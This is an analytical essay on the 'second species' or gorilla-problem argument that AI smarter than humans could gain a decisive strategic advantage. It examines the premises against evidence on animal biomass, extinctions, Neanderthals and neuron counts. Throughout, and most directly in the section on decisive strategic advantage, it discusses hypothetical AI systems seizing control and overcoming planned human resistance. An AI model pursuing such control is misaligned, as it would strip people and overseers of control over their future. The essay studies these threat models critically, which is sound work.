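# Human dominance over other animals as evidence that AI could gain a decisive advantage

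## The argument and its terms

The argument from human dominance starts from the fact that humans decide what happens to gorillas, chimpanzees and many other animals. It attributes this power to humans' greater intelligence and concludes that artificial intelligence (AI) systems more intelligent than humans could come to decide what happens to humans. Writers on AI risk also call it the second species argument or the gorilla problem. It is popular partly because it is short. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in a 2024 essay that he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk.

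Whether the argument works depends on why humans are dominant. The intelligence reading is that humans are dominant mainly because individual humans are more intelligent than individual members of other species. The culture reading, which comes from researchers in cultural evolution, is that humans are dominant mainly because of large-scale cooperation and know-how accumulated by many people over generations. Fortune (2026) ran a popular version of this view in an article on the "collective brain" (a connected population that innovates by sharing and recombining ideas), which called the usual picture of success through brilliant individuals "at best a partial truth". Both readings can explain human dominance over gorillas, but they have different implications for what an AI would need to dominate humans in the same way.

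### How its proponents put it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread the argument. According to the Oxford Martin School's description of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), other animals have the advantage in muscles and claws, but humans owe their position to their cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and humanity's fate would likewise depend on machines if they surpassed human brains in general intelligence. The book's publisher, Oxford University Press, specifies how large the gap must be. In its summary, machines could become as powerful relative to humans as humans are relative to other animals only if machine brains surpassed human brains by as much as human brains surpass those of other animals.

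*Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, quotes a 2015 talk in which Bostrom asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals never flicked humanity's off switch, even though they had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "the gorilla problem" to name the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines of substantially greater intelligence. Gorillas, he writes in a line quoted in the Cato Institute's review of the book, have "essentially no future" beyond what humans allow them. This is strictly a question and not an argument, but the comparison worries only someone who already suspects that intelligence put gorillas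 in that position.

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "second species" for his version of the argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a human's.) Ngo wrote that humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. He argued that AIs will eventually become better than humans at the kinds of task that maintain this control, and that if those AIs don't want to obey, humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". Ngo compares humans and AIs by what they can get done, so disputes about brains affect his version less than Bostrom's.

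Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's main claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as summarised in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the book's online supplement, they note that over thirty years humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. They argue that something about human brains let people walk on the Moon and put the fate of the planet in human hands, whether or not anyone can define it precisely. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* makes a similar comparison with specialist animals. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale swims miles down, but humans have used machines to fly faster and dive deeper, although their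 ancestors were never selected for flight or for life in the deep ocean. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the chimpanzee comparison a common analogy and cites Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet as an example.

### The premises

AI Impacts has tried to set out the argument in steps. The first is that humans dominate other animals primarily because of superior cognitive abilities. AI Impacts concludes from this that if another "species" with greater abilities appears, people will no longer decide how the future goes, and most of what could have been good about it will be lost. The last step is that AI will be that "species".

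A lot happens inside that "therefore". It carries the reader from one case, humans, to a rule about any species whatever. It also runs together the loss of control and the loss of nearly everything worth having, and the loss of value follows only with a further claim about what AI would do once in control. With the generalisation out in the open and the claim about value gone, the argument looks like this:

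1. Humans control the fate of other animals.
2. They do so because of superior cognition.
3. AI will exceed humans in that same respect.
4. The relation between cognition and control that holds between humans and other animals will also hold between AI and humans.

Conclusion: AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning an advantage large enough to let it take complete control of the world.

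Premise 1 is the least controversial. AI Impacts tests it by looking at who gets land that both humans and other animals want, and humans tend to get it.

Premise 3 is hard to pin down because "cognition" covers so many abilities. As AI Impacts points out, a calculator does sums better than any human, but it doesn't dominate anyone. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* extends the worry to much more capable systems. It argues that AI abilities don't line up on a single scale, so an excellent IQ test score doesn't justify assuming broad ability elsewhere, and strange mistakes don't prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Carlsmith (2021) sensibly replies in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that which of two houses is better to live in also depends on many dimensions, yet a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. An AI could satisfy premise 3 while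 remaining worse than humans at some things, as long as it was better at whatever gave humans control over animals. We would then need to work out what that was.

Some people reject premise 4's comparison between species outright. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool that humans can and should keep control of, and criticises both utopians and doomsayers for picturing it as akin to a separate species. If that is right, even a very capable AI would not relate to humans as humans relate to gorillas, because gorillas never built humans or put them to work.

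### Five definitions

People on both sides use most of the key terms loosely. Here they have fixed meanings.

- *Intelligence* is an individual's ability to learn, reason and solve new problems, apart from the knowledge that others have given it. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a newcomer who studies the map of a town can find her way to any address, while her neighbour who memorised three routes is lost on a fourth.
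- *Social learning* is learning by observing or copying others, or from their teaching. A child who picks up a knot by watching her mother's hands is learning socially.
- *Cumulative culture* is know-how that people pass on and improve over generations until it exceeds what one individual could invent in a lifetime. The ocean-going sailing ship is an example, since generations of shipwrights added to hulls, rigging and rudders that they had inherited.
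- A *stock of know-how* is everything a population can draw on at a given time in the way of techniques, tools, institutions and written knowledge. A city's stock includes its surgeons' procedures, its courts, its machine tools and the contents of its libraries.
- A *decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. A state that could disable every rival's weapons in an afternoon, before any rival could respond, would have one.

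This sense of "intelligence" is narrower than the one Yudkowsky and Soares use. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent, and they divide that work into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about a chosen outcome). Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition assumes the conclusion. Google Maps can predict a commute but cannot clear the traffic, whereas if intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition.

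The objection is a little unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, who give reasons for tying prediction to steering. They argue that predicting the physical world well sometimes requires designing experiments, and noticing halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets, which takes planning. Still, their definition causes a problem when applied to human dominance. If "intelligence" means skill at steering the world, then "humans control other animals because they are more intelligent" comes close to "humans control other animals because they are good at controlling things". That can hardly be false, and it doesn't help identify which AI abilities would matter. Carlsmith avoids this problem by using "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and expressly not better at "achieving objectives". On his usage, premise 2 could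 turn out to be wrong, so it makes a substantive claim about history.

### Whose cognition?

"Superior cognition" in premise 2 can refer to what one individual can do with its own mind, or to what a whole population can work out, store and act on together. Proponents move between these senses without saying so. Bostrom, for instance, credits human brains, which belong to individuals, with "complex social organization and the accumulation of technical, economic, and scientific advances", which belong to populations. The economic historian Brad DeLong fully adopts the population sense, calling humanity a "superintelligent anthology intelligence", something collective and cumulative and not just a set of individual brains. The metal shells that beat the falcon and the whale fit either sense, since outflying the falcon could be credited to the human mind or to the aircraft industry.

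Yudkowsky and Soares's definition covers both, since predicting or steering doesn't require a particular physical form. One of their examples is the stock market, which predicts short-term share prices for a huge range of companies far better than any individual can.

That example also shows why the ambiguity matters. An AI system that could price shares better than any trader would have exceeded humans in the individual sense. It could still lose money, because it would be betting against the market, which pools what all the traders know. Even when Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years on Bank of America, he was out-predicting the market about just one of a huge number of companies.

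The argument from human dominance can go wrong in this way if "cognition" changes meaning partway through. If the word means individual ability throughout, the argument is that each human out-thinks each ape and an AI will out-think each human, so the AI will take the dominant position humans held. If it means the capacity of a population throughout, the argument is that human societies know and coordinate more than any group of apes, and AI systems taken together will know and coordinate more than human societies, so the AI systems will take that position. Someone might dispute the premises of either version, but both are coherent.

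The argument fails if it explains human dominance by the abilities of individuals but AI dominance by those of populations, or the other way round. If humans control apes because of what human populations know and do jointly, then one AI being cleverer than one human tells us little about whether it could gain control, because it would still have to outdo all of humanity, including its laboratories, factories and armies. If humans instead owe their position to individual brainpower, then a population of AIs that knew more than humanity, but had no member cleverer than a human, would lack the advantage that put humans in control.

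People can easily slip into the mixed version because the standard evidence for human power is what populations have done (Moon landings, particle accelerators), while the standard evidence for AI progress compares a system with individuals (a chess master, an exam candidate).

A defender can try to join the two senses by making one the cause of the other. In Oxford University Press's summary of Bostrom, human brains *developed* the technologies and social organisation that make people powerful, and Ngo's wording has the same structure. This position is reasonable and avoids equivocation, but it requires a further claim, that the AI's greater individual ability would turn into more know-how and better organisation than the large store humans already have. One counterargument on AI Impacts' list, whose primary author is Katja Grace, is that human dominance plausibly comes from this store of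 culture and artifacts rather than from individual minds.

### What AI could do and what it would want

The conclusion is that AI could take control, just as humans could exterminate gorillas whether or not anyone wants to. None of the four premises is about motives, so predicting a catastrophe requires a separate argument about goals, which proponents generally supply. Ngo's full case has four claims: people will build superintelligent AIs; these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; the goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. Only the first and last claims concern capability. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo reports that he is most confident in these two, judging each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise separate skill from aims (two equally good generals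 can fight on opposite sides of a war) and discuss what machines would want in later chapters.

Ngo writes that human success required a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. If so, premise 2 leaves out part of the explanation. The argument can still support a conclusion about what AI *could* do, but human history can't be used to forecast what intelligent systems *will* do, since humans wanted things that an AI may not want.

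### Carlsmith's reservations

Although Carlsmith thinks the worry behind the argument is sound, he calls the argument itself "suggestive, but far from airtight". He observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths. A defender can answer that the gap between chimpanzee and mouse is the wrong size or the wrong kind, but this concedes that greater intelligence brings control only under certain conditions. Premise 4 then holds only if AI meets those conditions.

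Carlsmith also notes that human control over other species has limits, and that it is debatable whether intelligence, even counting the culture and technology that go with it, best explains the control humans do have. He adds in a footnote that a single human with no help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which is the reason that counts most against premise 2 in its individual sense.

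The reservation he treats as more important is that humans will control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. But he says this leaves largely open whether that control will be good enough, and he finds the analogies between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering".

In his longest footnote on the subject, Carlsmith notes that the most powerful human actors have been countries, companies and ideologies equipped with technology, not unaided individuals. He adds that non-human agents can also form groups and invent technology, and that a corporation with no humans in it would be free of the limits that human abilities and values place on ordinary corporations. Even so, he concedes that the warning against building more intelligent agents might mislead people about the role of individuals compared with groups, and of intelligence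 compared with technology, culture and trade. He suggests that a proper version of the warning might have to assume a fuller automation of human thinking than his own report does. His probability for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 (about 5% in April 2021, above 10% by May 2022) rests on a different argument, which does not use the comparison with chimpanzees. That argument starts from AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power today, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion.

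## What human dominance is and how often intelligence brings it

The first premise of the argument from human dominance is that humans control the fate of other animals. This is plainly true of gorillas and much less true of mosquitoes, and for animals in between it depends on what counts as control. Researchers have measured several things that might count, including how much of the world's animal weight is human, how much land humans use and how many species they have helped wipe out.

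### Weight, land and extinctions

The most quoted figures are for biomass, the combined weight of all the living things in a group. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated 0.06 gigatonnes of carbon for humans, 0.1 for livestock and 0.007 for wild mammals. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues published a new count of wild mammals in 2023. Using that count, Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts mammal biomass at 36% humans, 59% livestock and pets, and 5% wild mammals.

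The same research group has since extended its estimates back to 1850. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), the combined mass of wild mammals has fallen since then from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while that of humans and their domesticated animals has reached about 1.1 billion. Nautilus (2025) reports that wild mammals' share of all mammal biomass fell from around half to roughly 5%.

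The estimate for wild mammals is the least certain of these numbers. Luca Santini and colleagues multiplied local population densities by the size of each species' range and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, whereas Greenspoon's team had estimated about 20 million for all wild land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that this method overcounts because researchers mostly study animals where they are abundant. The method would imply, for instance, that eastern grey kangaroos outnumber Australians twenty to one. The reply seems good, but the dispute matters little here, since even 55 million tonnes is small next to a billion.

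A bigger problem is that biomass doesn't measure control. Cattle make up 38% of mammal biomass, slightly more than humans, but they don't control the planet. In Bar-On and colleagues' census, termites and a single species of Antarctic krill each weigh about as much as humanity. The mammal figures are evidence of human control only because we already know that humans decide how many cattle there are.

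Land use is more relevant to the premise. Livestock occupy 26% of the world's land, and a third of arable land grows their feed, according to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*. Regional studies also mostly support AI Impacts' claim that humans tend to win conflicts over land. In Zambia's parks, game ranches and game management areas, *Underperformance of African Protected Area Networks* found an average of 268 kg of wild hoofed animals per square kilometre where people had settled and 1,755 kg where they hadn't, though some of the gap may be because people settled where game was already scarce. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* found that 37 of the 51 mammal species it surveyed in this dry forest region of Brazil have lost more than half of their former range.

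The exceptions also depend on human decisions. The Caatinga sites that still have the most mammal species are in protected areas, and Zambian areas with money from companies or charities had several times more wildlife than areas without it.

Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, around half of land mammal species heavier than 40 kg died out, and Bar-On and colleagues say that human activity contributed. Ritchie (2021) puts the loss at more than 178 species. Researchers still disagree about how much of it was due to hunting and how much to a changing climate. Even if hunting caused most of the extinctions, killing off a species is a crude form of control, and the hunters may never have known they were doing it.

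### Where control runs out

Humans do much worse against small animals that breed quickly. Rats live in almost every large city despite centuries of poisoning and trapping, and mosquitoes still spread malaria. People eradicated smallpox, but they have no comparable control over microbes in general. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that bacteria weigh over a thousand times as much as humanity. About 90% of that mass is deep underground, where people barely affect it.

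Controlling one species can also affect another in unplanned ways. Wild boar have benefited from the displacement of predators such as wolves, according to Scientific American.

So premise 1 is safest if it claims only that humans can usually decide what happens to large, slow-breeding animals, if they care enough to try. That is enough for the comparison with gorillas, but it doesn't settle which animals humans would most resemble if they faced a more powerful AI. People are large and breed slowly, like gorillas, but they are also numerous and widespread, like rats, with eight billion of them spread across every continent.

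A more radical objection is that control is the wrong thing to measure. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that when humans judge success by technology or by how much a species changes its environment, they pick criteria that intelligence helps a species meet. He proposes persistence, meaning how long a lineage lasts before extinction, as a measure that doesn't favour clever species. By that measure humans have achieved very little. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, whereas horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion.

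Klotz also looks at mass extinctions, such as the one 66 million years ago, when an asteroid impact wiped out about 76% of species. The survivors tended to have small bodies and broad diets or to live in burrows or water. Palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped species survive. Humans went from farming to nuclear weapons in about 10,000 years, and Klotz thinks general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species using it.

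I don't think the comparison of ages is fair.

The comparison sets one young species against whole lineages, since the figure for horseshoe crabs covers several related genera. The equivalent lineage for humans would be something like the mammals, which also survived the asteroid impact. Humans have existed for only 300,000 years, so they have had no chance to last longer, and Klotz accepts that it is too early to draw conclusions. He also concedes that no species in past mass extinctions was intelligent enough to anticipate an asteroid and do something about it.

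How long a species survives doesn't bear on premise 1, and Klotz agrees that humans are ecologically dominant. Horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years, yet drug companies still bleed them to test injectable medicines. Klotz's argument is more useful as a warning that a species can control others without being safe itself.

### When the power came

Humans gained most of their control over other species recently. In the timeline below, the early human dates come from Klotz, the extinctions from Bar-On and colleagues, the weights from Our World in Data, and the population in 1700 from *Livestock–wildlife interactions*.

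| When | What happened | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| About 300,000 years ago | First *Homo sapiens* | |
| 100,000 years ago | Almost all land mammals are wild | 120 million tonnes of land mammals |
| 77,000 years ago | Signs of symbolic thought and complex toolmaking | Perhaps a few hundred thousand people |
| 50,000 to 3,000 years ago | Around half of large land mammal species die out | |
| 10,000 years ago | Farming begins | 90 million tonnes of land mammals |
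| 1700 | Eve of industrialisation | About 600 million people |
| 1850 | Industry spreads | 250 million tonnes of land mammals, 200 million of them humans and livestock |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | |
| Today | | Over 8 billion people and about 1,100 million tonnes of mammals |

The earliest weights are rough estimates. According to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, the media and campaigners have largely ignored the uncertainty in estimates of mammal biomass before the great extinctions. But the recent growth is so large that the overall pattern doesn't depend on the earliest weights. Farming began only after about 97% of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed, and more than four-fifths of the growth in mammal biomass since then came after 1850.

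Skulls from around 300,000 years ago already held brains about as large as those of people today, although brain shape kept changing for much of the time since. Human power grew enormously over the same period, so brain size can't explain the growth by itself. A defender of the intelligence reading can say that large brains made the growth possible and that something else determined when it happened. They can also suppose that some late change in the brain mattered more than its size. That might help to explain the symbolic objects of 77,000 years ago, but not why farming and industry came so much later.

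The extinctions complicate this picture, because they show that people had a lot of power over large animals before they had farms. Our World in Data estimates that the world probably had fewer than 5 million people at the time. So the kind of dominance that matters most to the gorilla comparison doesn't require industry, or even a large population. It still took a long time to appear, since the extinctions started some 250,000 years after the first *Homo sapiens*.

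Machines account for much of humans' later dominance. The Weizmann Institute of Science describes a measure that multiplies a species' total weight by the distance it travels in a year. Humans score 40 times as high as all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods combined, but only six times as high counting only walking. These ratios are approximate because the total for wild land animals could be off by a factor of about three, according to *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*.

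### Does intelligence bring dominance in other species?

The second premise is that humans' superior cognition lets them control other animals. This would be easier to believe if more intelligent species generally controlled less intelligent ones. AI Impacts objects that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to have dominated them in any sense.

Elephants' failure to control moths is a weak test of what their intelligence could achieve, since the two rarely want the same things and an elephant may have nothing to gain from controlling moths. The elephants' own decline is more informative. On the Weizmann Institute's figures, African elephants alone weighed about as much in 1850 as all wild land mammals do today. Their intelligence did not save them from a huge decline once they faced people with guns and a market for ivory.

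Comparisons between similar species are fairer, and biologists have made many of them using brain size relative to body size as a rough stand-in for intelligence. Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007) found in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* that adult birds die at lower rates in species with relatively larger brains. The team studied 224 species from polar, temperate and tropical regions, according to the Harvard Gazette (2007). The differences in brain size can be large. A cockatoo's brain, for example, is three to four times as heavy as that of a grouse of about the same weight.

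Daniel Sol and other colleagues had earlier studied how birds fare when people release them in places where their species has never lived. *Big brains, enhanced cognition and response of birds to novel environment* (2005) reports that larger brains help birds cope with new conditions by making them more likely to innovate, which ties the advantage to behaviour and not only to anatomy. *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* found a similar pattern in more than 400 introductions of mammals, where species with relatively larger brains were more likely to establish themselves. *Slowly but Surely* found that young primates survive better in larger-brained species.

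The evidence on extinction is more mixed. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes Eric Abelson's work on carnivores over the past 40 million years, which found that in most species a doubling of brain size went with considerably lower odds of extinction. Among mammals alive today, though, Abelson found that bigger brains go with a higher risk of endangerment. One explanation, which Klotz takes from a 2016 study, is that large-brained mammals have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Abelson himself thinks humans have "completely changed the landscape of extinction". If he is right, intelligence below the human level helped species survive for most of the last 40 million years but was no longer enough to protect them once a much more powerful species arrived. People who worry about AI could reasonably see this as some evidence that human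 intelligence might not be enough to protect us from a much more powerful AI.

These studies measure whether animals survive, whether they establish themselves in new places and whether their species dies out, not whether they dominate other animals. A cockatoo that outlives a grouse gains no control over what happens to grouse. Some of the animals that have done the most damage to others after arriving somewhere new are also not especially clever. The brown tree snake, for example, wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds after reaching the island by accident in the mid-twentieth century.

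Intelligence often helps animals survive, but more intelligent species do not generally take control of less intelligent ones. Humans are the one clear case, and how much a single case can prove is a separate question.

### The Neanderthals

The closest thing to a second case is the replacement of one kind of human by another. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of *Homo sapiens* spreading through Europe. Bostrom asked why neither chimpanzees nor Neanderthals had flicked humanity's off switch, and he answered by pointing to human intelligence.

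Neanderthals are an awkward example of intelligence bringing dominance, because their brains were about as large as ours. *Homo sapiens* may still have been more intelligent, since brains of the same size can differ in organisation, but this is hard to establish from skulls and stone tools. There are also several other explanations for why Neanderthals disappeared. *Homo sapiens* may have lived in larger groups with wider contacts, and so had better tools and more help in bad years. Neanderthals were few and often inbred, which made them vulnerable to bad luck and sudden changes in climate. New diseases may have contributed. Interbreeding also absorbed some of them, and most people alive today carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

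These explanations are compatible, and their combined effect may not have needed to be large. Suppose that in each generation one population raised 2% more surviving children than the other. After 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, it would have grown more than fiftyfold relative to its rival. An advantage that small, which nobody alive at the time would have noticed, could have come from slightly better planning, but it could equally have come from warmer clothing or more reliable neighbours.

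This makes the Neanderthals' extinction poor evidence that intelligence brings dominance. It shows that a slight advantage, if it lasts, can be enough for one population to replace another completely, but that advantage need not have been greater intelligence.

### Dominance and decisive strategic advantage

The argument concludes that AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. Human dominance over animals is a precedent for something rather different.

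Human dominance came slowly. The extinctions of large mammals stretched over more than 40,000 years. Industrial hunting was much faster but still took decades. The total weight of marine mammals has fallen from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to 40 million, and the Weizmann Institute of Science attributes the damage mainly to whaling in the mid-twentieth century.

Human dominance was also unplanned. No group of early humans set out to rule the other species, and the people who killed the last mammoths probably didn't know that no others were left. A decisive strategic advantage doesn't strictly need a plan either, but it does need a holder that could use it to take control. Humanity as a whole has never been such a holder, because its power over animals is spread among billions of people who compete with one another, and no person or government has ever been able to direct all of it. This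 is one reason humans find it hard to stop harming wildlife even when many want to. Commercial whaling of the great whales ended about 40 years ago, and their populations have only partially recovered.

Finally, other animals couldn't foresee human dominance. Chimpanzees couldn't have known that an unremarkable African ape would one day decide their future, and they never had a chance to act together to prevent it. Humans therefore had no chimpanzee moves to anticipate and block, although Bostrom's question about the off switch suggests otherwise. With AI, humans can discuss the risk before it arrives, inspect the systems and decide whether to build them. An AI that wanted to take control against their wishes might therefore have to overcome planned resistance, which humans never had to do with any other species.

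This gap makes human dominance weaker evidence for a sudden takeover by a single AI, but it is less reassuring about gradual change. Humans gained power over other animals without a plan or a leader, through many small advantages that no one had reason to treat as a turning point. If AI systems gained power in the same way, people might foresee the general danger and still struggle to tell when to stop.

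## The case for individual intelligence

The most developed case for individual intelligence is the theory of the "cognitive niche", which the psychologist Steven Pinker set out in *The cognitive niche* (2010). He took the name from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

The theory starts from the fact that almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that would do better to keep it. Prey have therefore evolved speed, stealth and armour, and plants have evolved poisons. The animals that eat them evolve ways around these defences, such as a liver that breaks down the poison, which favours better defences. Each round of this arms race takes many generations.

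Humans can get past a defence by figuring out how it works. Suppose a hunter notices that antelopes always take the same path to water. She can dig a pit there, see how the first antelope got out and dig a deeper one the next week. The antelopes can't respond that quickly, because an inborn fear of pits would have to evolve. Pinker thinks this difference in speed gives humans a "tremendous advantage", and he points to the large animals that died out when prehistoric people first entered new regions.

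Reasoning is one of three abilities in the theory, along with cooperation with people outside the family and language with grammar. Pinker argues that the three evolved together because each makes the others more valuable. For example, someone who teaches a neighbour to fish still knows how to fish, so people lose little by sharing knowledge and can gain favours in return. The theory still belongs to the intelligence reading because it attributes human power to abilities that evolved in each person's brain. Pinker thinks it "superfluous" to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how the human mind evolved.

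Pinker also explains how a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could later do physics. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that it could never have produced such a brain and that a superior intelligence must have guided human evolution. Pinker argues that people reuse their understanding of objects and forces to think about abstract things. English speakers say that an inheritance "went" to Fred, as if it had travelled, and they can infer that it is no longer where it was. This matters because much of humans' present power depends on science and engineering, which early hunters did not need.

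### Tracking, digging and poison

Pinker's evidence comes mostly from hunter-gatherers. In *Why doesn't rationality seem to matter anymore?* (2021), an extract from a later book, he describes how the San of the Kalahari Desert track animals. They infer that a pointed track belongs to a springbok, which needs a good grip, and a flat one to a kudu, which has a lot of weight to support. They know they can run down a steenbok in the rainy season, when wet sand forces its hooves open, and a kudu in the dry season, when loose sand tires it. They also argue about causes. One tracker claimed that the lark's song dries out the soil and makes roots good to eat. Two others disagreed, saying that the sun dries the soil and the song is only a sign of the season.

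Pinker got these examples from Louis Liebenberg, who has worked with San trackers for decades. In *The Origin of Science*, Liebenberg (2013) distinguishes simple and systematic tracking from "speculative" tracking, in which hunters form a hypothesis about what the animal is doing and where it will go. He suggests that speculative hunts may have been the first to involve creative human culture.

Pinker's best example of improvisation is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, which the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon recorded. The hunters recognize an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its entrance, fill it with smoke, seal the other exits and listen at the ground for movement. On one occasion, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, one man tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened for the noise and marked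 the spot. He laid the vine along the ground to measure the distance, and they dug there and found the armadillo at the first attempt. He seems to have solved a new problem, although he may have seen someone else use the same method before.

There is now direct evidence that hunters used poison 60,000 years ago. In *Direct evidence for poison use on microlithic arrowheads in Southern Africa*, Isaksson, Högberg and Lombard (2026) found toxic plant compounds on five of the ten small stone arrow tips they tested from a South African rock shelter. According to *Potential biomarkers for southern African hunter-gatherer arrow poisons*, the San's light arrows would probably be useless against larger animals without poison, and hunters often track their prey for days while the poison works. Isaksson and colleagues argue that such hunting requires planning and causal reasoning, because the poison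 acts chemically and the animal collapses long after the arrow hits it.

It also requires know-how that one hunter might struggle to invent. *Traditional Glue, Adhesive and Poison Used for Composite Weapons by Ju/'hoan San* reports at least 25 poison recipes in southern Africa. One combines four or five beetle pupae with powder from baked seed pods and an extract of acacia bark. The plant that Isaksson and colleagues think is the most likely source is much easier to use, since its juice only needs to dry in the sun. A single observant person could perhaps have discovered that poison, but Isaksson and colleagues still credit the hunters with a "knowledge system".

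A bigger problem for Pinker is that his argument about speed fits the culture reading equally well. If hunters took twenty generations to perfect a recipe, that would be about 500 years, which is still quick compared with antelope evolution. The arms race explains why learned techniques beat evolved defences, but not whether most of those techniques come from individual inventors or long traditions. Pinker also cites data showing that hunter-gatherer men don't bring in as many calories as they eat until they are 18, and bring in the most at 32. He concludes that hunting depends on knowledge, which seems right, but older hunters already know much of what a young man learns in those years.

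### Three times as many neurons

If evolution gave humans unusual powers of reasoning, their brains should differ from those of other apes. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel compared them by counting neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain. She breaks brain tissue down into a liquid and counts the cell nuclei in it. Herculano-Houzel (2013, *In the Light of Evolution*) estimates that the average human brain has 86 billion neurons, about three times as many as she predicts for a chimpanzee. The table adds approximate counts for the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which is heavily involved in planning and reasoning.

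| Species | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 28 billion (predicted) | About 8 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.5 kg | 33 billion (predicted) | About 8 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | About 16 billion |
| African elephant | About 4.5 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Neuron counts are a better measure than brain weight because different groups of mammals pack neurons at different densities. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a rodent with a brain as heavy as a human's would have only 12 billion neurons. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about ten times as large. The human brain fits the primate pattern, and Herculano-Houzel calls it "a scaled-up primate brain". She also doubts that brain size relative to body size is the right measure within primates, although biologists often use it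 to compare species. Capuchin monkeys have larger brains relative to their bodies than gorillas do, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

Her first version of this idea was too simple. In the 2013 chapter she predicted that humans have more neurons than any other animal. A year later Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, reported that an African elephant has three times as many as a human. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, and *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* puts the number in its cortex at only 5.6 billion. The number of neurons in the cortex may therefore matter more than the total. One exception is the long-finned pilot whale, which Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 to have about 37 billion neurons in its cortex. But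 whales have no hands, and Pinker lists grasping hands, a diet that included meat and life in groups among the things that made intelligence useful to human ancestors.

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain or has different proportions. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites an old measurement in which the prefrontal region, which is involved in planning and decisions, makes up nearly 30% of the human cortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. But a later study directed by Herculano-Houzel found that the region has the same share of cortical neurons in humans as in other primates, as Neuroscience News reports in *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as the cortex of other great apes, but the same layers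 and proportions of cell types.

Proponents of the intelligence reading argue from how similar humans and chimpanzees are. The two species had a common ancestor six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and their brains still have similar structures. Yet humans have nuclear weapons and number over eight billion, while chimpanzees survive in shrinking African forests. If a threefold increase in neurons caused that difference, a small improvement in a mind can bring an enormous increase in power. Bostrom reasons similarly in *Superintelligence*, where he calls humans' advantage in general intelligence "modest". People worried about AI infer that a mind somewhat better than a human's might gain an equally large advantage over humans.

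The human brain's high energy use gives this some support. The brain uses about 516 kilocalories a day, a quarter of the body's energy, and natural selection wouldn't have kept such a demanding organ if it didn't help people survive and reproduce. But the benefit could have come from learning other people's techniques as easily as from inventing new ones. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors may only have had enough energy for the extra neurons once they cooked their food, and cooking is itself a technique people have to learn.

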